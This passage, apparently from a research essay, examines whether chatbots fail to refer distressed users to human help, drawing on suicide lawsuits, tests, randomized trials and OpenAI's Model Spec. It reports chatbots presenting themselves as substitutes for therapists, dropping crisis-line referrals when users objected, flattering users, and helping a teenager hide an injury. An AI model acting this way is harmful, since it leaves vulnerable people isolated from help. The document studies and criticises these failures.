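ChatGPT helped Zane Shamblin early on with approaching a therapist, but it also gave him a crisis number along with a false promise of a human. A simple count of referrals would include both, so it matters how a chatbot makes a referral as well as whether it makes one. In the Ceccanti and Peralta lawsuits, families allege that a chatbot gave a man with delusions nothing to help him find a therapist, and that another gave a suicidal 13-year-old no resources.

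### Four ways to fail

The woman described earlier has slept four hours a night for two months. A chatbot could fail to get her to a doctor in at least four ways.

| Failure | What the chatbot might write |
|---|---|
| No referral | "That sounds exhausting. Try a warm bath and no screens after nine." |
| Referral dropped | "It's worth telling a doctor." She replies that doctors never listen. "Fair enough, let's leave doctors out of it." |
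| Referral undercut | "You could see a doctor. Or just stay here and tell me more." |
| Chatbot as substitute | "You don't need a therapist for this. You have me, and I'm awake at 3 a.m." |

A researcher who searched the log for the word "doctor" would identify only the bath advice, and perhaps the last reply, as failures to refer the user to a clinician, because the other two replies would count as referrals.

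An offer to keep talking can be harmless. 404 Media reports that when Austin Gordon, whose death led to another suit against OpenAI, told ChatGPT he wanted his ex-girlfriend back, it answered, "Keep coming back here when you need." It also told him that getting back together was a bad idea at that point. Such an offer becomes a problem when the chatbot presents it as an alternative to a person who could help. A chatbot can offer company and a referral together, as in "Stay here with me while you ring your sister."

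Some lawyers define the last failure much more broadly. Advocate Magazine's *ChatGPT will see you now* argues that ChatGPT gives unauthorized medical advice when it addresses conditions like depression or addiction. But explaining what depression is, or how a therapist treats it, can make someone more likely to book an appointment. The chatbot becomes a substitute for the therapist when it suggests that people who talk to it don't need the appointment.

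### Why ratings could work against referrals

Someone who has just typed four paragraphs about their marriage may take "have you considered counseling?" as a brush-off and rate it badly. It is unclear whether people usually react this way, since the evidence from Meta's assistant was mixed.

A referral can also end the conversation that the user is supposed to rate. Suppose 100 people in distress get a reply urging them to call someone. Forty leave the chat to make the call and are glad they did, but none of them returns to rate the reply. Of the 60 who stay, six rate it, two with a thumbs-up and four with a thumbs-down. The company sees 33% approval. If the 40 who left had rated as often as the others, they would have added four thumbs-up, and approval would have been 60%.

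Suppose the chatbot writes that reply half the time and "stay and talk to me" the other half, and 55% of raters approve of the second reply. The table uses the same formula, with β = 0.05.

| Ratings used in training | Approval of the referral | Referral's share after training |
|---|---|---|
| From everyone, including those who left | 60% | 73% |
| Only from those who stayed | 33% | 1.3% |

Although the users in this invented example prefer the referral, training nearly eliminates it because the people it helped most are missing from the data. Training on engagement could have the same effect more directly. For one of its signals, Chai counted the last replies before a user left as failures, which would include a reply that persuaded a girl to close the app and find her mother.

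Training on ratings could also encourage referrals. Meta's users tended to leave a heart as they signed off, so a warm referral might earn one from people who say goodbye before calling for help. A company could also ask users the next day whether they had reached anyone, and train on that answer instead.

### Joseph Ceccanti's question about a therapist

Joseph Ceccanti, 48, lived in Astoria, Oregon, where he and his wife, Kate Fox, were trying to create a nature-based sanctuary for people in need. He used ChatGPT for the project and later confided in it. The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), one of the firms representing Fox, says he began confiding in it "as isolation grew and his social circle thinned". So even by the account of Fox's lawyers, some of his isolation may have come before he relied on ChatGPT.

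Ceccanti had been having religious delusions when he asked ChatGPT about seeing a therapist in April 2025. *ChatGPT told them they were special* (Bellan and Silberling, 2025) reports that, according to the complaint, ChatGPT gave him no information to help him find care and presented more conversations with itself as the better option. It told him it wanted him to be able to say when he was sad, "like real friends in conversation, because that's exactly what we are."

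The published quotation doesn't include his question or mention therapy. A human friend could say something similar and then help him find a therapist. But if the lawyers have described the rest of the reply accurately, ChatGPT presented itself as a substitute to a man who was losing touch with reality.

This should have been an easy referral, because Ceccanti had raised the idea himself. ChatGPT could have written, "Yes, I think you should see someone, and soon. I'm a program, so I can't tell how you're really doing. Shall we find a doctor or therapist near Astoria now? Would you like Kate to come with you?"

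The brush-off theory also explains his case poorly, since a person who asks about therapy would probably be pleased to get help finding it. The role ChatGPT was playing may explain more. His wife's lawyers say it had begun responding as a sentient being called "SEL". A chatbot that writes as a devoted companion may stay in that role when the user needs something else, whether or not training rewarded that particular reply.

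Ceccanti did later reach clinicians. After Fox begged him to stop using ChatGPT, he quit abruptly, had a psychiatric crisis and went to the hospital. Tech Justice Law's *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes the hospitalization as an involuntary commitment. He improved for a while, then went back to ChatGPT and abandoned therapy, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center. A friend helped him stop again. Soon afterward, a behavioral health center evaluated him and released him within hours. He died by suicide that day, about four months after he asked about a therapist.

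The claim that Ceccanti abandoned therapy after returning to ChatGPT is the strongest sign of crowding out in his case, because he already had professional support. But his delusions may have been coming back, which could have led him both to return to the chatbot and to quit therapy. The lawyers' summary doesn't quote anything ChatGPT wrote about therapy at that point.

A referral in the April reply might still have brought him to a doctor before the crisis, and people with psychosis generally do better when treatment starts early. It's harder to blame the lack of a referral for his death, since his wife, a friend and two sets of clinicians had all tried to help him before he died.

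OpenAI gave the same response as in Shamblin's case. It also told Bellan and Silberling that it had added local crisis resources and reminders to take breaks. In an earlier statement quoted in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, the company said it had trained ChatGPT to direct people to professional help but that its systems sometimes "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations." Neither statement addresses what ChatGPT told Ceccanti about therapy.

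### Juliana Peralta and Hero

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, downloaded Character.AI in August 2023 and began confiding in Hero, a character based on one in the video game *Omori*. At first she wrote about her friends and difficult classes. Later she told Hero 55 times that she felt suicidal, according to CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025). She had used the app for less than three months when she died that November, so she told Hero this more than four times a week on average.

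Her parents, Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta, sued Character.AI and Google in September 2025. They allege that the app "did not point her to resources" and did not tell them, report her plan to the authorities or stop chatting with her. The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025) summarizes this allegation and quotes a chatbot reminding her it was there "to lend an ear whenever you need it".

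The chats are less one-sided. *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (The Washington Post, 2025), whose reporters viewed 300 pages of them, describes two referrals by Hero: it suggested that Juliana tell people in her life how she felt, and it advised her to see a therapist when her mother made an appointment.

Juliana's parents could still be right about "resources" if they mean a crisis line. Character.AI confirmed that it first added a pop-up with a crisis line number around October 2024, roughly two years after the app's launch and 11 months after her death. Google, Facebook and TikTok had shown similar messages for years. A pop-up that appears when a user types certain phrases doesn't depend on how a company trains its model, so we can't infer anything about ratings from its absence.

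Hero's main failure was that it didn't treat the danger as urgent. When Juliana wrote that there was no hope and that she was going to write a suicide note, Hero told her to stop, then said they had to "work through this together, you and I." It was right to object, but its plan included nobody who could keep her safe. It could have dropped the character and written, "I'm a computer program and I can't keep you safe. Please go to your mom now and show her what you just wrote. If you can't, call or text 988."

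Juliana died about a week before her therapy appointment. Her mother, Montoya, had booked it because she had noticed what looked like common teenage problems, for which a wait of a week or two would have been fine. Montoya later said that Juliana had needed immediate hospitalization. She couldn't have known that from what she saw at home, and the messages that showed it were on Juliana's phone.

It's less clear that Hero reduced Juliana's contact with other people. Her parents allege that it persuaded her it was better than human friends, and that she no longer felt able to confide in family, teachers or counselors. Hero told her, "I'll never leave you out". But she also posted about her mental health on Discord and TikTok, and one post appeared to refer to suicide, so she was still signaling to other people. CBS News and The Washington Post don't report how many of the 55 disclosures led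 Hero to suggest telling someone. She could easily have missed two suggestions, but 40 would mean that Hero repeatedly encouraged her to tell someone and she didn't act on it.

Before the family filed the suit, a Character.AI spokesperson said the company couldn't comment on potential litigation but had invested "substantial resources" in safety. Google denied ever having a role in designing or managing Character.AI's models. The companies agreed to settle several such suits in January 2026, and Law360's page for this case, *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, lists the settlement news.

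### Alice Carrier's objection to crisis lines

Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, wrote to ChatGPT about suicide over 16 months. The complaint that Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed for her mother in June 2026 includes replies from throughout that time, so it shows more clearly than the other two cases how referrals changed.

| Date | What ChatGPT did |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Suggested a person she trusted, a crisis line, therapy and a safety plan |
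| January 2025 | Encouraged her to seek human connection after she said she wanted to hurt herself |
| June 1, 2025 | Said she needed someone to sit with her, and added, "Let me be that person" |
| Around July 1, 2025 | Suggested a crisis line, then withdrew the suggestion when she objected |
| Evening of July 1, 2025 | Gave a crisis number and told her to reach out to someone, but invited her to keep talking |
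| July 2, 2025 | Didn't encourage her to contact anyone in their last conversation, according to the lawyers |

Her mother's lawyers blame the decline on GPT-4o. The good advice in March 2024 came from an older model, but they also describe the reply in January 2025 as appropriate, and GPT-4o was already the default by then. So the change might have come from later updates to GPT-4o, its stored memory of her, or the way the conversations developed.

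In the most revealing exchange, Alice wrote that crisis lines just "call the cops on you or hang up on you" and that she was tired of people recommending them. The lawyers say GPT-4o gave way when she pushed back "even slightly", which understates how strongly she objected. Her fear had some basis, because crisis services sometimes send emergency responders without the caller's consent.

GPT-4o told her that calling one could "feel downright dangerous" for people like her. "So I'm not going to push that," it wrote. "Not tonight." It said she deserved "real, gentle support".

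Part of this reply was reasonable. Many people feel rejected when they confide something painful and get a phone number in return. Some will learn to avoid the words that trigger that response, and a chatbot can't refer someone who has stopped mentioning the problem. If GPT-4o had just repeated the number, Alice might have closed the chat or stopped telling it the truth.

But she had refused only crisis lines, and GPT-4o didn't suggest any other human help in the reply the lawyers quote. It also made her fear worse by agreeing with it so completely. A better reply would have been: "OK, no crisis line. I don't want you to be alone tonight, though. Which friend would you let come over? I'll help you write the text."

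Alice did have such a friend. On Alice's last day, the friend set out to visit her, realized her own bus pass had expired, and offered to take a taxi instead. Alice didn't want to inconvenience her and told her not to come. None of the quoted messages shows that ChatGPT knew about the visit, but Alice might have mentioned it if ChatGPT had asked who could come over.

This exchange fits the theory about ratings better than Ceccanti's or Juliana's case does. A user said she disliked a referral, and the model dropped it and adopted her opinion. Any training that made GPT-4o more agreeable could have had that effect, even if nobody had rated a reply about a crisis line. We can't tell from this exchange whether she would have left after a firmer reply, because the model gave in and she kept talking.

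### How often chatbots refer people in tests

Lawsuits involve conversations that ended badly, so they can't show how often chatbots make referrals. Researchers have measured this by sending prepared messages to chatbots.

McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) asked 13 clinicians to sort 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk. They then put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each (9,000 replies) and recorded whether the chatbot answered directly or responded another way, such as by declining or naming a hotline. None of the three directly answered any question at the highest level of risk, and ChatGPT and Claude always directly answered those at the lowest. The chatbots didn't meaningfully distinguish among the three levels in between.

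That isn't quite a referral rate, because a chatbot can answer a question and also suggest a doctor, or refuse and suggest nobody. But the middle levels matter most here, because much of what Juliana and Alice wrote was about loneliness and quarrels rather than a plan. A chatbot that reacts only to the most alarming questions will miss many early chances to suggest talking to a person.

Pichowicz and colleagues (2025) tested 29 chatbots with messages that became steadily more suicidal, based on a standard clinical scale. None met the researchers' criteria for an adequate response, though 15 met a looser standard. The other 14 were inadequate. Chatbots commonly failed to provide emergency contact information. The sample included many small mental health apps, so the results are weaker evidence about ChatGPT.

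OpenAI reports better results for GPT-5. In October 2025, its automated graders judged 91% of the model's replies acceptable in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that the model stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations. That is well above the 73.5% that the Raine family's lawyers cite for GPT-4o, but the two tests used different conversations and standards, so the gap doesn't measure the improvement. OpenAI's standard also covers things other than referral, such as whether a reply gives dangerous information.

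A referral can also appear outside the model's reply. In December 2025, CBS News reporters told a Character.AI chatbot that they wanted to die, and a link to mental health resources popped up. They closed it and kept chatting for as long as they liked, while still expressing distress. Character.AI would pass a test that counted referrals, even though the link interrupted the conversation only once.

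All of these tests used models that companies have since replaced. They also mostly reward a chatbot for mentioning help, which detects only the first of the four failures. To test for the other three, researchers could have the simulated user refuse the first suggestion, as Alice did, and check whether the chatbot suggests someone else. They could also count the replies that mention help but end by inviting the user to stay, and vary whether the refusal comes in the third message or the hundredth.

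### Good advice that nobody else hears

Before her death at 29, Sophie Rottenberg had been confiding in a ChatGPT therapist persona called Harry. The chatbot did urge her to seek support from other people, including professionals, and suggested ways to cope. Her mother, Laura Reiley, described Sophie's death in a New York Times essay in August 2025.

Sophie already had a human therapist. She told ChatGPT that she hadn't revealed her suicidal thoughts to anyone and didn't plan to. About two months before she died, she did tell her parents, but reassured them they needn't worry. Her mother, Reiley, wrote that the chatbot had helped Sophie build a "black box" that hid from others how serious her distress was, but didn't accuse it of killing Sophie.

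Counting referrals would not reveal this problem. Telling Sophie to see a professional couldn't do much when she was already seeing a therapist and hiding the most important fact from her. A more useful reply would have addressed what she was hiding: "Your therapist can't help with something she doesn't know. Could you show her this conversation, or shall we write two sentences you can send her before your next session?" Sophie might still have said no. A human therapist who learned that a patient was in immediate danger could have acted without the patient's agreement, but ChatGPT had no way to do that.

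The same question arises in Adam Raine's case. OpenAI counts more than 100 referrals in his logs, but each one relied on Raine, who was 16 and suicidal, to seek help himself.

Joshua Enneking, a 26-year-old in Florida, may have wanted ChatGPT to alert someone. The Social Media Victims Law Center alleges that he asked it when its human reviewers would report a conversation. It answered that this was rare and usually required "imminent plans with specifics". On the day he died, he gave it such plans, and his family's lawyers say he waited hours for help that never came. Their reading of his motive is plausible, though he could also have asked to find out what would get him reported. If they're right, it would have helped him more to hear that nobody was coming and that he had to call someone himself.

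Automatic alerts would address this, but even a careful system would alert many families by mistake. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some users would also be in danger from the relative who got the message. Letting users choose a contact while they are well would avoid that danger. It might not have helped Sophie, who could have declined to name anyone for the same reason she kept the truth from her therapist.

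## Whether chatbot use replaces other support: trials and interviews

A lawsuit covers one person's case, so it can't show how much that person would have confided in friends, relatives or clinicians without the chatbot. Studies that follow hundreds of users can give a better estimate, especially if researchers randomly choose who uses which chatbot or who has to stop. In the best trials so far, people saw others more when they gave up AI for two weeks, but making a chatbot friendlier or more flattering hasn't measurably reduced the time people spend with each other.

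### Lonely people may use chatbots more

Surveys often find that heavy chatbot users are lonelier, but loneliness could be causing the chatbot use. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 adults have few friends, and half of those 200 talk to a chatbot every day, compared with a tenth of the other 800. Then 100 of the 180 daily users (56%) have few friends, compared with 12% of everyone else. A survey would find daily users more than four times as likely to have few friends, even if chatbot use had no effect on how many friends people have.

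Some of this probably happens, since *The Rise of AI Companions* linked having few close ties to companion-like use of chatbots. It found no link between having few close ties and how intensively people used chatbots overall. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) covers this research, but its headline goes further than a one-time survey can support.

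Repeated surveys of the same people can show which change came first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people used social chatbots more, they later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single survey question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a later loss of connection. The results differ by measure, and the effect could run in both directions.

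The order of events is harder to establish in *Living with AI Companions*, for which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, those who used chatbots more intensively or confided in them more spent less time with other people in person. But the researchers measured in-person time only in that survey, so they can't tell whether chatbot use reduced it or people turned to Character.AI after losing touch with friends. The most intensive users at the start were also less likely to return for the second survey, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistical corrections can't fully make up for the missing people.

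### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Random assignment removes reverse causation because participants' loneliness doesn't affect which group they are placed in. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

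The trial had nine groups, each combining one way of using the chatbot with one type of conversation. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice. They talked about anything they liked, a personal topic such as what they were grateful for, or a non-personal topic such as how history shaped technology. Four questionnaires measured loneliness (1 to 4), socializing with family, friends and others (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5), and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

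Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, though, so either change could have come from the season or the holidays.

Only the trial's differences between groups could show cause and effect. In the March 2025 text, people who used either of the two voices ended up a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, and people assigned personal topics ended up a little lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. The coefficients for loneliness were only 0.03 or 0.04. No assignment had a statistically significant overall effect on socializing.

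Even these small differences are doubtful, because the researchers adjusted for how long people chatted. People assigned the expressive voice chatted for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those assigned text. At six minutes a day, the adjustment therefore compares typical users of the expressive voice with unusually keen users of text, which partly undoes the random assignment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a different version of the paper on MIT's website, states in its abstract that "no significant effects were detected from experimental conditions".

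The trial's best-known finding is that people who used the chatbot longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less social at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so other circumstances could explain the link. For example, someone whose friends were away in the third week might have chatted longer and also seen fewer people.

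This trial didn't vary any of the four behaviors, but it used an automated classifier to measure some related ones. The classifier labeled about 23% of ChatGPT's text messages as reminding people of the value of human connection, and about 4% of the neutral voice's messages as overlooking distress without suggesting that the user contact another person. These rates differed between text and voice, but the tone, topics and length of conversations did too, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the reminders.

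### A chatbot with adjustable friendliness

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled the chatbot's behavior more precisely. They wanted to vary how much it sought a relationship with the user, which it could do by joking, confiding, expressing emotion or claiming to have had life experiences.

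A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to these partway through:

h → h + λv

Here h is the model's internal state, v is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. The team trained v on pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. A positive λ made the model, Llama-3.1-70B, friendlier, and a negative λ made it more formal. Unlike a written instruction, the vector kept working when users asked the chatbot to change its manner.

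The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults and randomly assigned each to one of five chatbot settings, from −1 to 1. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also separately randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

Friendlier versions increased attachment. On a 100-point scale, people who used the friendly versions rated their sadness when the week's conversations ended about 6 points higher than people who used the formal ones, and their sense of being understood about 10 points higher. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in the future. The effects were strongest at the moderate setting of 0.5, because many people found the friendliest version off-putting.

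But the friendliness didn't noticeably change their social health, a score that combines loneliness with how connected people are to family and friends. The friendlier versions scored 0.04 standard deviations better, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average.) If the friendlier chatbots did push people away from others on average, the effect over four weeks must have been very small. The friendliness had no effect on emotional health either.

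This is stronger evidence than the correlation with time in the MIT trial, because the assignment was random and the estimate is precise. But it compares friendly chatbots with formal ones, so it can't show whether both displaced some human contact. A few people could also have withdrawn a great deal without changing the average much.

The researchers didn't target any of the four behaviors in this trial. A friendly chatbot might tell users that it understands them, but the researchers didn't train it to claim that nobody else does or to criticize anyone's family. The vector did make the model more sycophantic in separate tests, so the friendlier versions may also have agreed with people more.

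The trial is also a reason to distrust early ratings. People rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. With the invented student's starting share of 5% and β of 0.05, training on a gap of 0.11 would raise the share of friendly replies to about 32%, while a gap of 0.04 would raise it to about 10%. A company that trained on ratings from the first week would therefore build a much friendlier chatbot than its users would want a month later.

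### Three weeks of flattery

A more recent trial came closer to the four behaviors by varying how readily a chatbot agreed with people about their personal lives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. They chose from topics in which someone had done something questionable or was considering it, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

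If a participant wanted to end a friendship over something minor, the sycophantic version would probably have approved. So for at least some people, this trial varied whether the chatbot approved of withdrawing from others, though the researchers don't report results for that topic alone. The neutral version makes the trial more informative than the short experiments on quarrels, which compared flattery with outright criticism.

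People who used the sycophantic version spent as much time with others as people who used the neutral one, but they were less satisfied with that time (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). The gap between how understood they felt by other people and by the chatbot was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. They also had a weaker preference for asking close friends and family for advice over asking the chatbot.

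The student would still have gone to the Friday dinner but enjoyed it slightly less. Three weeks may be too short for disappointment to lead to canceled dinners, or disappointment may never have that effect. The satisfaction result is also less certain than a main outcome would be, because the team preregistered it only as exploratory.

A single conversation may have a similar effect. In another of the team's experiments, 592 people discussed a problem with a chatbot and then imagined raising it with someone they would normally confide in. After talking to the sycophantic version, they expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small, but they suggest how a flattering chatbot could replace a conversation without criticizing the other person. A referral could counter this if the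 chatbot made it before the user felt finished with the subject.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the overall effect of AI use in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. In mid-2026, they randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

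People who stopped for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the others. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also interacted with more people in person and felt more supported. They didn't spend significantly more time socializing over the whole period, but the gap grew as the two weeks went on. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the trial ended.

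This is the best evidence that chatbots replace some human contact, but it has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness and contacts. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. All participants had also said they would give up AI for $40 a week, so the people most attached to it may not have taken part.

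The four behaviors are unlikely to explain much of the result. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. Some said that without AI they asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. Crowding out depends on how the chatbot behaves, but even a well-behaved assistant could have replaced these exchanges, because someone who gets a recipe from ChatGPT has one less reason to ask a relative.

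The trial also casts some doubt on the MIT finding about heavy users. If time with a chatbot makes people lonelier, those who used it most each day should have benefited most from stopping. Zhao and colleagues found no such pattern, although people with older accounts did benefit more.

### How users describe it

Interviews, unlike averages, can show why someone chose a chatbot over a person. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 US adults who used general chatbots at least weekly for their mental or emotional health. Eight of them kept diaries for four weeks, seven joined focus groups and eight gave a final interview.

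For most participants, the chatbot filled gaps in their support rather than replacing it. They used it when a therapist wasn't available, or for worries that seemed too small or too shameful to tell a friend. One participant who used it to talk through feelings said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through, but I don't." This person would appear in a survey as an isolated chatbot user, although the chatbot hadn't caused the isolation.

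In other accounts, the chatbot came closer to replacing other support. One man said he had stopped therapy "because of cost and everything" and found it helpful to examine his thoughts with a chatbot. Having the chatbot might then have made it easier not to look for a cheaper therapist. He later built a romantic persona, spent hours at a time with it, and described something like withdrawal when he cut back. Another participant took questions to the chatbot that were meant for friends "who just weren't available at the time". Those friends might have answered the next day, so some small conversations probably never took place.

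Some participants also complained that the chatbot validated whatever they wrote or kept asking questions after they had tried to stop. One said its questions made her spiral, and that talking to a human therapist then resolved the problem, so the chatbot made her distress worse without replacing her other support.

Vecchione and colleagues argue that a chatbot can gradually displace therapy and friendships. They rely partly on the three-week trial of flattery, which found a shift in where people wanted to seek advice but no fall in the time they spent with others. Their own interviews offer better evidence that people turn to chatbots because of cost, distance and shame.

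The 24 frequent users whom Volpato and colleagues interviewed were also more worried about replacement than affected by it. Twelve raised concerns about sycophancy, addiction or isolation, mostly as things that could happen, sometimes to other people. One feared that people would "use it as a substitute to actually engaging with other people", and another described a loop in which isolated people use chatbots more and become more isolated. Eleven wanted chatbots to work more closely with human support, and one of them called AI a "bridge" for places with few psychologists.

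Both studies recruited people who were still using chatbots for support, so they could easily have missed people who had quit because a chatbot damaged a friendship or who were too withdrawn to answer a flyer. Volpato and colleagues also excluded anyone taking medication for their mental health, so their interviews can't show much about whether chatbots replace psychiatric care.

### When chatbots help or make no difference

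The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues in which AI companions reduced loneliness about as much as interacting with a person did. That could be a real benefit for someone with nobody to call at 3 a.m., without harming anyone else. But a drop in loneliness doesn't show whether a person's other support has grown or shrunk. A shy person who feels better might gain the confidence to call a friend, or might no longer feel the need to.

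Longer trials have been less encouraging, but they haven't shown harm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who used a companion chatbot with people who played word games. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people took part for 21 days, and the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. A month later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. With so few participants, the trial could have missed a small effect.

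In a trial of 296 new university students, some texted a randomly chosen classmate every day for two weeks, some chatted with a supportive AI "friend", and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only texting a classmate reduced loneliness, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. So even if chatbot use doesn't replace contact with other people, it may ease loneliness less than the same amount of time spent texting a near-stranger.

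Older people who live alone might benefit more, since they often have fewer chances to see anyone. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older people who live alone, in which frequent users of an AI smart speaker were less lonely after two months. But people who are already doing better may find it easier to use such a device every day, so reverse causation could make the speaker look more helpful than it is. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomized trials with 190 people and found no significant reduction in loneliness, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

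Chatbots can also help people talk to each other. One of Volpato and colleagues' participants tried a way of approaching their partner that they had learned from a chatbot, and reported that "the situation became better". It is less clear how often chatbots lead people to see a clinician. The trials described here don't report whether participants made or kept appointments, so this benefit would not appear in their results even if it were common.

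### The missing experiment

The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* concludes that studies have documented displacement in some groups but haven't yet measured it as a causal effect across the population. Zhao and colleagues' trial partly fills that gap for AI use as a whole, but the trials leave the effects of the four behaviors largely unmeasured.

| Trial | What differed between groups | Closest of the four behaviors | Contact with other people |
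|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and topic | None | No significant overall effect |
| Kirk and colleagues | How much the chatbot sought a relationship | Claiming special understanding, but only loosely | No clear change in social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | How much it agreed with the user | Approving of withdrawal, on some topics | Same amount of time, less satisfaction |
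| Zhao and colleagues | One day or two weeks without AI | None | More in-person contact without AI |

A trial to fill this gap would randomly assign people to assistants matched in tone, response length, memory and knowledge but differing in the four behaviors. One version would approve of skipped dinners, take the user's side against relatives, leave out referrals and claim a special understanding of the user. The other would do these things only with good reason. Further groups could change one behavior at a time, since leaving out a referral and insulting a relative may have very different effects.

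It would be unethical to build the first version and give it to people in distress. But a company could start with its current assistant, which probably shows some of these behaviors already, and give half of the participants a version trained to avoid them. Nobody would then get a worse assistant than before. The researchers would need to check the conversations to confirm that the two versions behaved differently, and to give both groups the same protections in a crisis.

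They would then follow people for at least six months, because a friendship can survive three bad weeks. Each month they would ask whom participants had seen, called or confided in, and whether they had made or kept an appointment with a clinician. With permission, they could also ask a friend or relative, since a participant might report that all was well after a chatbot had convinced her that her friends were toxic. They would have to ask why a contact had ended, so that they didn't count leaving a violent partner as a harm.

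The trial might need to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual significance threshold, it would need about 15.7/d² people per group. If the behaviors reduced everyone's contact by 0.1 standard deviations, about 1,600 people per group would be enough. But the behaviors might affect only 2% of users, the share who were gameable in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. If they reduced those users' contact by a full standard deviation, the average difference would be 0.02 standard deviations, and the trial would need about 39,000 people per group.

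OpenAI could recruit that many people more easily than any university, since it already tests candidate versions of ChatGPT on some of its users. Researchers could also recruit people at higher risk, such as those who often discuss relationships with a chatbot and have few other people to confide in. If a quarter of them were susceptible, about 250 people per group would be enough.

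## Rules that name these behaviors: company documents, statutes and state suits

Nobody has run a trial like that, but companies and lawmakers have written rules about some of the four behaviors. OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to avoid isolating people of any age. Washington State's detailed ban on encouraging isolation protects only minors. California requires chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis line but does not ban isolating users. China's rules also protect adults, but only in services that offer continuing emotional interaction. Nine US states are also suing OpenAI, and most rely on older laws against misleading consumers.

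### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 27, 2025 version added a section called "Respect real-world ties". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the section discourages language or behavior that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even if the user sees the chatbot as a companion. Its examples cover emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness.

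OpenAI gave this section its highest level of authority, called "root", which no instruction in a conversation can override. So if another company builds a product on an OpenAI model and tells the model to play a devoted boyfriend, it still shouldn't talk the user out of seeing friends.

The section clearly applies to approving of withdrawal and to claiming to be the only one who understands. Its examples on relationship advice may also cover siding against family. OpenAI covers referrals separately, in its guidance on self-harm, delusions and mania. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17. ChatGPT should encourage them to involve parents, other trusted adults or professionals when there is a credible risk, and it should refuse to help them conceal harm. Nine months before OpenAI published these principles, ChatGPT told Adam Raine how to hide an injury, which would have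 broken both.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's release note doesn't mention real-world ties, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the principle on real-world ties has probably survived in some form.

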